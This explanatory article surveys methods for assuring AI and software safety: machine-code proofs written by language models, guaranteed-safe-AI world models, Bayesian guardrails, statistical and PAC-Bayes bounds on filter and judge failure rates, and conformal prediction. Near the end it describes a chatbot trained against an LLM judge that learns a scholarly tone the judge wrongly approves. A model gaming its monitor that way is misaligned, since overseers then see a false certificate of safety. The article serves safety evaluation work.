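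Relying on a proof about a program also means trusting the software that the program runs on. A programmer who blogs at kirancodes.me ran random inputs through a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

One way to take less for granted is to prove properties of the machine code that the processor executes rather than the source code that programmers write. Such a proof doesn't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, but it does depend on a formal description of the processor and usually of the operating system. Three groups published such proofs within three weeks in the autumn of 2026.

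### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest of these projects, by number of programs, is described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. It covers 123 libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, for example to read a file format. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to the library. A program called a fuzzer runs this code on enormous numbers of partly random inputs to find ones that cause a crash.

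The researchers turned these fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 entry points that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. There are far too many such inputs to test, a number with more than 150 million digits.

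Starting from existing tests was a clever way to get hundreds of specifications without writing each from scratch, but most of these specifications require little. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, and might well satisfy the theorem.

The work took a few weeks. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C, took years of expert effort, but that proof establishes more. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

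OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. It also gives about 600,000 lines for a binary (a compiled program) with 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. The total works out to an average of about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 programs, which is consistent with the lower figure if 600,000 is typical and a few much longer proofs raise the average.

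Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. A proof about a repaired library does not cover anyone who still runs the old version. Anthropic's published materials include proofs for targets that needed no code changes and specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 therefore counts only successes, and calculating a success rate would require knowing how many entry points Claude attempted.

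The theorems describe a single-threaded program that contains all the code it needs and runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget. The proofs therefore do not cover bugs that arise when several threads run at once, problems with code loaded while the program runs, or faults in real hardware. They also do not cover any part of a library that the entry points never reach.

The RISC-V proof does not automatically apply to a library compiled for x86, because the machine code is different. x86, the design in most servers and desktop computers, is much more widely used than the relatively simple RISC-V but harder to model, as Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved the behaviour of one x86 program running under Linux from start to finish, and they believe this is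 the first published proof of its kind.

Claude also proved some stronger properties. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The description might have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves around 850 disagreements, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET. Confidence that the proof used an accurate description of CPython therefore rests partly on a sample of programs.

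### The Signal proof

Google DeepMind's project examined a single piece of software in more depth, libsignal, which is the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several security properties of libsignal's machine code for AArch64, a 64-bit Arm processor design common in phones. One is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secret again after such a theft.

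The division of labour guards against the faults that Tolmach and Klaus describe. A person guides one AI agent in writing the specification and then approves it. Other agents search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. An agent that fails to prove the theorem therefore can't quietly replace it with an easier one.

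Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof. The company's announcement on the same day, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". The figures can both be true, but the paper's is more specific. A more useful number for a buyer is the roughly 26,000 lines that the proof rests on, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. Only people and tests check these lines. There is one for every 250 lines of proof, but they are still about three times as many as the lines of C in seL4, so reviewing them properly is a serious job.

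As with the libraries, the proof is narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it covers a small test program built around libsignal, for one-to-one sessions and messaging, and not the whole library. The proof therefore does not establish that Signal is secure.

### Ordinary code and trained models

All these proofs are about ordinary code and don't establish anything about what a trained model will do, even if the model runs on the verified software. Size remains an obstacle to proofs about the model itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives size as the first reason for doubting formal methods in AI.

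Proofs about the surroundings can still limit the damage a model does. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that protect AI models from the most capable state attackers. The design divides the system into separate parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols where the parts have to communicate. Engineers might also prove that a sandbox, the restricted environment in which an AI agent works, never lets the agent write to a file outside its own folder. This guarantee would hold even though nobody can predict the agent's behaviour. But the agent could still write bad advice in a file inside the folder, and a person could follow it.

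To rule out that sort of harm, a proof would have to cover what happens after the output leaves the computer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes "guaranteed safe" AI systems, which come with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

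The definition is broader than the word "guaranteed" suggests. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification in the modelled world. A proved upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts. An estimate of that probability counts as a weaker guarantee if it would converge on the right value given enough computing time. The world model can be a single description, a set of descriptions or a probability distribution over many.

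The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on this idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started and that is still running in 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and the use of such systems in society. The agency lists the programme's funding as open.

To see how the components fit together, suppose a learned controller runs the pump on a water tank. According to the world model, between 0 and 3 units of water flow into the tank each hour, and the pump can remove up to 4. The specification is that the level never goes above 10.

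Nobody needs to analyze the controller. An ordinary program can check each pump setting p and, if it is too low, raise it to at least the current level minus 7. Then the level an hour later is at most

level + 3 − (level − 7) = 10.

If the level starts at 10 or below, it never rises above 10. The pump can always run at the required setting, since a full tank requires only 3. In the modelled world, the tank will not overflow however well or badly the learned controller performs.

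Now suppose that a storm brings in 6 units an hour. The proof is still valid, but the tank overflows.

### Why the world model decides the answer

The storm is an instance of a general limit on such guarantees. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε in every world that the model admits. Suppose also that the probability that the true world is not among them is at most η. Harm can then happen in two ways. Either the true world is in the model and the system causes harm anyway, which has probability at most ε, or the true world is outside the model, which has probability at most η, and in the worst case harm is certain there. Adding these gives

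P(harm) ≤ ε + η.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.05, the limit is 0.050001. A better proof that makes ε a thousand times smaller lowers the limit only to 0.050000001, while a better world model that halves η cuts it almost in half. A supplier who advertises "a proved risk of one in a million" is reporting ε and omitting η, which makes up nearly all of the limit.

The result is an upper limit, and the actual risk may be much lower because not every mistake in a world model leads to disaster. If only one in a hundred of the omitted possibilities ended in harm, they would add 0.0005 to the risk instead of 0.05. But the buyer would need other evidence for that one-in-a-hundred figure, because the proof covers only worlds inside the model.

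The risk from ε also depends on the period it covers. If ε applies to one hour of operation, a year of 8,760 hours allows a risk of up to 0.00876 from this source. The 0.05 does not multiply in this way if it already refers to the whole year. Over long enough periods, the total risk from a small hourly ε can exceed η.

Engineers can reduce η by admitting more possibilities into the world model, but this often makes a strong guarantee harder to obtain. If the tank's world model allowed an inflow of 6 units an hour, it would cover the storm. But a pump that removes only 4 can't keep up with a steady inflow of 6, so no controller could meet the specification. The owner would have to buy a bigger pump or accept a weaker claim, which is useful to learn before the storm.

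The inequality also leaves out any harm that isn't in the specification, such as flooding in the downstream fields where the pump sends the water.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs cannot rule out the threats people care about most. Proofs work on systems with complete, explicit rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules in symbolic form. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which doesn't exist for something like a human body or a society. Dickson doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and finds it puzzling that its advocates have largely dismissed limits that practising engineers have known about for decades.

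Ammann, who helped write the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answered Dickson and the FAR.AI talk in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In Ammann's view, the critics ask for more than the proposal needs. A world model can be incomplete and deliberately pessimistic about what it leaves vague, as the tank model is when it allows any inflow from 0 to 3 without predicting the weather. A verifier can check what the AI produces, such as a plan or a piece of code, before anyone uses it, so nobody has to verify billions of weights.

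Omohundro, another co-author, made a different argument in the discussion below Dickson's post. Engineers can design a particular system from the start so that its safety is provable, and can refuse to build the ones they can't verify. Omohundro concluded that nobody needs a program that verifies software in general, which people often object is impossible. The objection is correct, and follows from the halting problem. Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would open the "floodgates" for safety applications.

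The forecast about theorem proving has come true, as the Fermat and Signal proofs show, but this has only a limited effect on Dickson's argument. Easier proving reduces ε, or the work needed to establish it. It does little for η, because Lean's kernel can't compare a world model with the world. Dickson's argument still holds for open-ended harms, such as a chatbot that gradually persuades people of something false, where it's hard even to say what the variables would be.

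Omohundro and Ammann have the stronger argument where people built the surroundings, because a pump, a computer network or a chip behaves according to a written design. Even there, engineers combine proof with testing. Chip designers often prove that small parts, such as the division circuit, are correct, and rely on randomised simulation for the larger design.

### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

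The tank's owner had to choose one range of inflows without being sure it was right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering many theories of the world and learning from data which are plausible. Before an AI system acts, a separate guardrail calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

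The guardrail can't determine which theory is true. Averaging over all of them isn't safe, because the true theory might predict disaster while a dozen others that seem more likely predict no harm. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is plausible and predicts serious harm.

A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data come in. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but there is a limit to how much. If the data really come from the true theory, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the current weight by the probability of harm which that theory predicts, and takes the largest product, m. The true theory is one of the candidates, so its own product can't exceed m. Dividing by the smallest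 weight it is likely to have gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ m / (δ × prior weight of the true theory).

This holds at every step, even if the data are not independent draws from a fixed source, so it is more robust than the filter's rate claim.

Suppose the true theory started with a weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05. To keep the risk of harm from an action below 1%, the guardrail must block any action whose m exceeds 0.000005. A theory with a weight of only one in 100,000 would then be enough to block an action if it predicted that harm was certain. With many theories, at least one will predict enough harm to block almost any action, which makes the guardrail safe but useless. More data can reduce this problem by pushing the weights of false theories towards zero.

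The formula also needs the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows, so the user has to assume a minimum. If the true theory isn't on the list, its weight is zero and the formula gives no bound. η again represents this possibility. A longer list makes the omission less likely, but spreads the prior more thinly and makes the calculation harder. An exact calculation is infeasible for any rich set of theories, and Bengio and colleagues leave the step from their theorems to a practical guardrail as an open problem. A working guardrail would limit the harm a system does, whatever its goals.

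## Bounding how often a system fails from a sample

A statistical bound requires only a way to run the system on randomly chosen cases and tell when it fails, whereas a proof requires a mathematical description of its subject, such as a network, a program or a water tank. The company could therefore establish that its filter's miss rate is at most 0.1% without looking inside the filter.

### A sample with no failures

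Suppose the company draws 3,000 of last month's dangerous requests at random and the filter flags them all. The true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. If the requests are independent trials, the chance of no misses in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter with a miss rate of 1% would almost never flag all 3,000, but one with a miss rate of 0.01% would do so about 74% of the time. The sample is therefore strong evidence against a miss rate of 1% but very weak evidence against 0.01%.

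The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which the chance of a clean sample is exactly δ = 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this gives 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. The rule of three is a convenient approximation, which puts the 95% limit at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The approximation is cautious because it overestimates the limit, giving 30% for ten trials where the exact formula gives 26%.

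By the same rule, the company would need about three million dangerous requests with no misses to claim at most one miss in a million.

### A sample with some failures

Now suppose the filter misses two of the 3,000 requests. The observed rate is 0.067%, which is below 0.1%, but the sample doesn't support the company's claim. The upper limit is now the value of p at which the chance of two or fewer misses is δ:

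(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² = δ.

Solving this numerically gives 0.21%. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and it works for any number of failures. The probability that its limit is below the true failure rate is at most δ, whatever that rate and the sample size.

| Misses in 3,000 | 95% upper limit | Requests needed to claim 0.1% with this many misses |
|---|---|---|
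| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

These limits are one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and allows an error probability of δ/2 at each end. For two misses in 3,000, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.008% to 0.24%. For no misses in 3,000, the two-sided upper limit is 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for the one-sided version. Anyone comparing two suppliers should check that both used the same version.

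### Choosing a system with the same data

The calculation assumes that the company chose its filter before it saw the results. Suppose instead that it trained 20 versions, ran them all on the same 3,000 requests and picked one that had no misses. If every version had a true miss rate of 0.1%, each would have about a 5% chance of having no misses. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version had no misses.

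They aren't independent, because all the versions faced the same requests, but the union bound applies anyway. It says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. Call a version bad if its miss rate is above ε. A bad version gets through n requests cleanly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With N versions, the chance that any bad one comes out clean is therefore at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

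ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For N = 20, n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.2%, twice the limit for a filter chosen in advance. With a thousand versions it would be 0.33%, and with a million 0.56%. The limit rises slowly because it grows with the logarithm of N. This is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the error ε.

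If the chosen version may have made some errors, a common form of the bound is

R ≤ R̂ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where R is the true failure rate and R̂ the rate in the sample. This form is crude when failures are rare. In the example it would add 3.2 percentage points, so the company would do better to calculate a Clopper–Pearson limit for each version with an error probability of δ/20.

N includes the versions that the company threw away. A buyer who sees only the winner's result can't make the correction, and should ask how many versions the company tried on those data.

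### From counting candidates to PAC-Bayes

Training is also a way of choosing among candidates. If the company calculates its bound from the data it used for training, N must count every network that the training could have produced. A filter with 4,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 3,000 examples, the formula then adds about 2.7, or 270 percentage points, to the failure rate. The resulting limit is useless because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing.

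The remedy is to divide δ unequally among the candidates. Before seeing the data, the company gives every candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and allows it an error probability of δ·P(h). The total error probability is still at most δ, and ln N in the formula becomes ln(1/P(h)). Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, base the weights on compression. A candidate that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69C. A network that has a short description and does well on its training data can then get a useful bound, no matter how many other networks were possible.

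PAC-Bayes theory extends this to a system that picks a candidate at random. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a bound of this type. A simpler and slightly weaker form of it is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / 2n).

- P is the prior, a distribution over candidates that has to be fixed without using the n examples. Nobody has to believe in it, since a poor choice makes the bound loose but not false.
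- Q is the posterior, the distribution over candidates after training. It can depend on the examples in any way.
- R(Q) is the average failure rate, on new cases from the same source, of candidates drawn from Q. R̂(Q) is their average failure rate on the n examples.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q away from P. If Q picks a single candidate h every time, it equals ln(1/P(h)).
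- The logarithm containing δ is the price of confidence. The 2 + √(2n) inside it is a small charge for a bound that holds for every Q at once.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for language models

The earliest bounds for language models were barely better than guessing. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues proved that a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters would predict the wrong next token (a word or piece of a word) at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a random guess. The bound for the ordinary model was vacuous, so they had to train the model in a highly compressed form that often wrote ungrammatical text.

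Earlier bounds counted each document as one trial, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead counted every token, using martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. With so many more trials, they could bound models that write well. The limit was 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B. It was higher for the model ten times larger because that model's longer description raised the limit more than its better predictions lowered it. But counting tokens also narrowed the claim, which covers fresh next tokens after passages that were in the data, not new passages.

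The newest bounds, from November 2026, are for judges, language models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Lamb and colleagues took judges that other companies had trained and adapted them to four datasets. Only the adaptation counts towards the description, because the original judge was fixed in advance, and they reduced the adaptation to 80 bits for a judge with eight billion parameters. In the formula above, 80 bits and 792 examples add about 0.2 to the error rate. An earlier way of storing the same adaptation took 576 bits, which would add about 0.5.

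| Dataset | Examples | Error on test data | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The ranges cover five judges, and the limits have 95% confidence. Judges adapted with LoRA, a standard method, were more accurate, with error rates of about 14% on BeaverTails, but all their bounds were vacuous because the adaptations took at least 800,000 bits. A supplier that advertises a PAC-Bayes guarantee may therefore have made its product slightly less accurate to get it.

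A buyer who can obtain fresh examples rarely needs PAC-Bayes. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) judges the best bounds for neural networks to be significantly weaker than estimates from separate test data. The comparison by Lamb and colleagues partly supports this. On the two smallest datasets, an ordinary bound was tighter once they held back about 10% of the examples, only about 80 for Egida. PAC-Bayes did better when they held back less, so it is most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to spare any. It also helps explain why a trained model works on new cases, which a test score can't do.

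### What the probability ranges over

A chatbot normally chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next. A harm rate of 0.1% can therefore describe very different chatbots. In one, one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. In another, every prompt gets a harmful answer one time in a thousand. A test that tries each of many random prompts once can't distinguish them, but the difference matters to an attacker. With the first chatbot, an attacker who finds a weak prompt can get a harmful answer every time. With the second, an attacker can use any prompt, and a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

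A sample may contain far fewer independent trials than answers. Suppose a tester takes 50 random prompts, collects 60 answers to each and finds no harm in the 3,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.1%. But if harm depends mainly on the prompt, the tester has effectively made only 50 trials, and the limit is 5.8%. The same problem arises if a sample of user requests contains hundreds of near-copies from one person's script.

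Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, handle the two sources of chance separately. They bound the accuracy of models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. With m prompts and n answers to each, the main penalty in their bound is proportional to

(1 + 1/√n) / √m.

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the 1/√n term in the bound, where n is the number of answers per prompt. With 64 answers that term is already 1/8, so a tester who wants a much tighter bound needs more prompts. For a compressed version of the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy in four subject areas. The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

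### Rare harm from a single prompt

Sometimes a tester wants to know how often a model responds harmfully to one prompt, such as a request for instructions to make an explosive. Because the prompt is fixed, the probability of harm comes only from randomness in how the model generates answers. The tester can collect many answers and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, but if none of the answers is harmful, the lower limit is zero, so the result is compatible with a model that never gives a harmful answer. If the true rate is one in a million, the tester would need about a million answers to expect one that is harmful.

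Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit by using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The possible answers form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If a harmful answer begins with tokens of probability 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the model produces that beginning with probability 0.001. Once the beginning is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The true probability of harm is the total for all such branches, so the total for the branches found so far can't exceed it. This lower limit involves no sampling and has no δ.

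Harmful branches are hard to find in an enormous tree. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and use the average difference to choose which branches to explore. If that difference is a poor guide, the search finds less and the limit is lower but still correct.

| Model and subject of the prompt | 95% interval from sampling | Lower limit from guided search |
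|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, chemical ingredients | 0 to 0.264 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a bomb | 0 to 0.052 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hacking Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0 to 0.102 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

These results are for the highest temperature tested (temperature controls how random the model's choices are), with the model choosing among the ten likeliest tokens at each step. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens in total. The upper limits imply that sampling produced between 10 and 100 answers per experiment. A realistic test, with more answers, would produce much narrower intervals, but the lower limit would probably still be zero if the true rates are close to those in the last column.

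The guided search proves that harmful answers are possible and provides examples that developers can use in further training. It doesn't show how likely such answers are. For the bomb prompt, the probability could be anything from about one in two million to one in twenty. The definition of harm was also crude. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. One answer about Wi-Fi that counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named Scapy, a common network tool.

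*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.1 and the real model with probability 0.0001, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the real model to fail, but it gives an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. The estimate can easily be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the real model does give.

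### Selecting a judge's instructions correctly

Many companies make a filter by writing instructions for a general-purpose language model to block certain requests. They usually try several sets of instructions and keep the best, which raises the same problem as the 20 versions of the filter. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose the best instructions without invalidating the guarantee.

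In their simpler procedure, CPS, a program writes 20 sets of instructions using only training data. The researchers then run all 20 on separate certification data and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each one's rate of missed attacks, allowing each a twentieth of the permitted error probability. From the sets whose limit is below the target, they choose the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. If none qualifies, CPS returns nothing, which happened in four of the 12 combinations of two models, two sets of attacks and three targets (10%, 20% and 30%).

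The other procedure, CRISP, rewrites instructions based on earlier results. Each new candidate then depends on the certification data, so CRISP has to restrict what the search can learn from them. It first calculates a limit from the training data. If that limit is above the target, it rejects the candidate without looking at the certification data. Otherwise it checks the limit against the certification data. If they support the limit, CRISP reveals only that the check succeeded. If they don't, it releases a rounded figure and counts the failure against a budget. The search stops when the budget runs out. CRISP certified instructions in all 12 settings.

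Whenever either procedure certified a set of instructions, the miss rate on untouched test data was at or below the target. But meeting a strict target could mean blocking many harmless requests. With the model gpt-4o-mini and a target of 10%, CRISP's filter blocked 42% of them in one dataset. The targets are at least a hundred times looser than the company's 0.1%. Certifying one of 20 candidates at 0.1%, with the 90% confidence that Jawad and colleagues used, would take about 5,300 attacks without a miss.

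A company can easily break the separation between development and testing without noticing. Suppose it finds two misses among its 3,000 requests, repairs the filter and runs it on the same requests again. A clean result no longer supports the 0.1% claim, because the company designed the repair to pass that test. *ProxyGuard* (2026) requires the final sample to be independent of training, calibration, the choice of threshold and even the choice of requirements. Data used for tuning count as development data, so the company would need to draw a new sample.

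### When the judge or the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that someone can recognise a failure. To test the filter, the company must first find dangerous requests. If it collects them from the requests that the filter flagged, the sample can't contain a miss, and even a terrible filter will get a perfect score. To avoid this, people have to label a random sample of all requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, finding 3,000 dangerous ones means labelling about three million.

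Because this is so much work, companies often use a language model as the judge. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of harmful answers but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It will report a harm rate of

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 1.09%,

which is more than ten times the true rate. If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can reverse the calculation:

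true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for accuracy and a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the target instead, so in this example a permitted harm rate of 0.1% becomes a limit of 1.09% on the rate the judge reports. Both methods estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of examples with trusted labels.

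A small labelled set isn't enough to correct the measured rate of a rare failure. If the tester estimates the false alarm rate at 0.8% instead of the true 1%, the corrected harm rate is 0.32%, three times too high. If the estimate is 1.2%, the corrected rate is below zero. Errors of this size are common with 500 labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small. Using one labelled set for several models is also risky because the judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Even when each model has its own labelled set, the corrections can be biased if the labelled answers differ from the answers in the test, and the paper's proposed diagnostic checks would not detect this.

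Using a judge during training can create a subtler problem. According to *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, learned evaluators and other substitutes for real feedback can introduce dependencies that violate a certificate's assumptions. The system may then appear certified while breaking its safety constraints. Suppose a judge wrongly approves harmful answers written in a scholarly tone. A chatbot trained to satisfy that judge may learn to use the tone, so the judge misses its harmful answers. The judge's detection rate on other chatbots then doesn't apply to this one, and a larger sample doesn't help because the judge repeats the same mistake.

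The workshop paper derives conditions under which a certificate is valid again. A simple precaution is to have people label a fresh random sample of the finished system's answers, and not to use those labels to train either the system or the judge.

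## Attaching a guarantee to individual predictions

A limit on the failure rate describes a system as a whole, but someone acting on one answer wants to know how far to trust that answer. Conformal prediction, selective prediction and randomised smoothing each supplement every prediction with information that helps them judge this.

| Method | What the user receives | A typical promise |
|---|---|---|
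| Split conformal prediction | A set of possible answers | On average, at least 90% of the sets contain the right answer. |
| Selective prediction | An answer, or no answer | With 95% confidence, at most 10% of the answers given are wrong. |
| Randomised smoothing | An answer and a radius | With 99.9% confidence, no change to the input smaller than the radius alters the answer. |

None of these promises gives the probability that a particular answer is right.

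### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose the company with the filter has another model, which sorts dangerous requests into 20 categories such as weapons, fraud and malware. The model gives each category a probability, but these probabilities may be badly wrong, so the company can't take "80% fraud" at face value. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The company collects n requests not used in training, and people label each with the right category. For each request, the company calculates a score that is high when the model gave the right category a low probability, such as one minus that probability. The company then chooses an error level α, sorts the scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as its threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new request, it returns every category that scores at or below the threshold.

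With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the company returns every category with a probability of at least 0.15. A request that the model rates 90% weapons gets the set {weapons}, and one that it rates 50% malware and 30% fraud gets {malware, fraud}.

This works because the score for the new request's right category can be ranked with the scores of the 99 labelled requests. If the 100 requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right category exactly when the new score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this figure. The formula uses n + 1 to include the new request. With 100 labelled examples, the company has to use the 91st score, because the 90th would give coverage of only 90/101, or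 89.1%.

The argument assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, but a bad model gives large sets. If the 90th score were 0.99, the company would have to return every category with a probability of at least 1%, which could be all 20. The set would almost certainly contain the right answer but be useless. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine labelled examples, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so every set contains every answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score gives needlessly large sets.

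### The average and the calibration you actually have

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the new request and the 99 requests used for calibration. A company calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, so its coverage is fixed at an unknown value that may be below 90%.

If requests are independent and scores have no ties, the coverage after one calibration follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples, so the standard deviation is about three percentage points. About 46% of calibrations give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 9,999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

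A buyer who wants a guarantee about the specific calibration that was done can ask for a PAC-style one, such as "with 95% confidence, the coverage of this system is at least 90%". The supplier only has to choose a more conservative threshold. With 99 calibration examples, the 95th score is enough, by the same binomial calculation that bounds a failure rate. This makes the prediction sets larger and raises their average coverage to 95%. The PAC-style guarantee requires independent draws from one source, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

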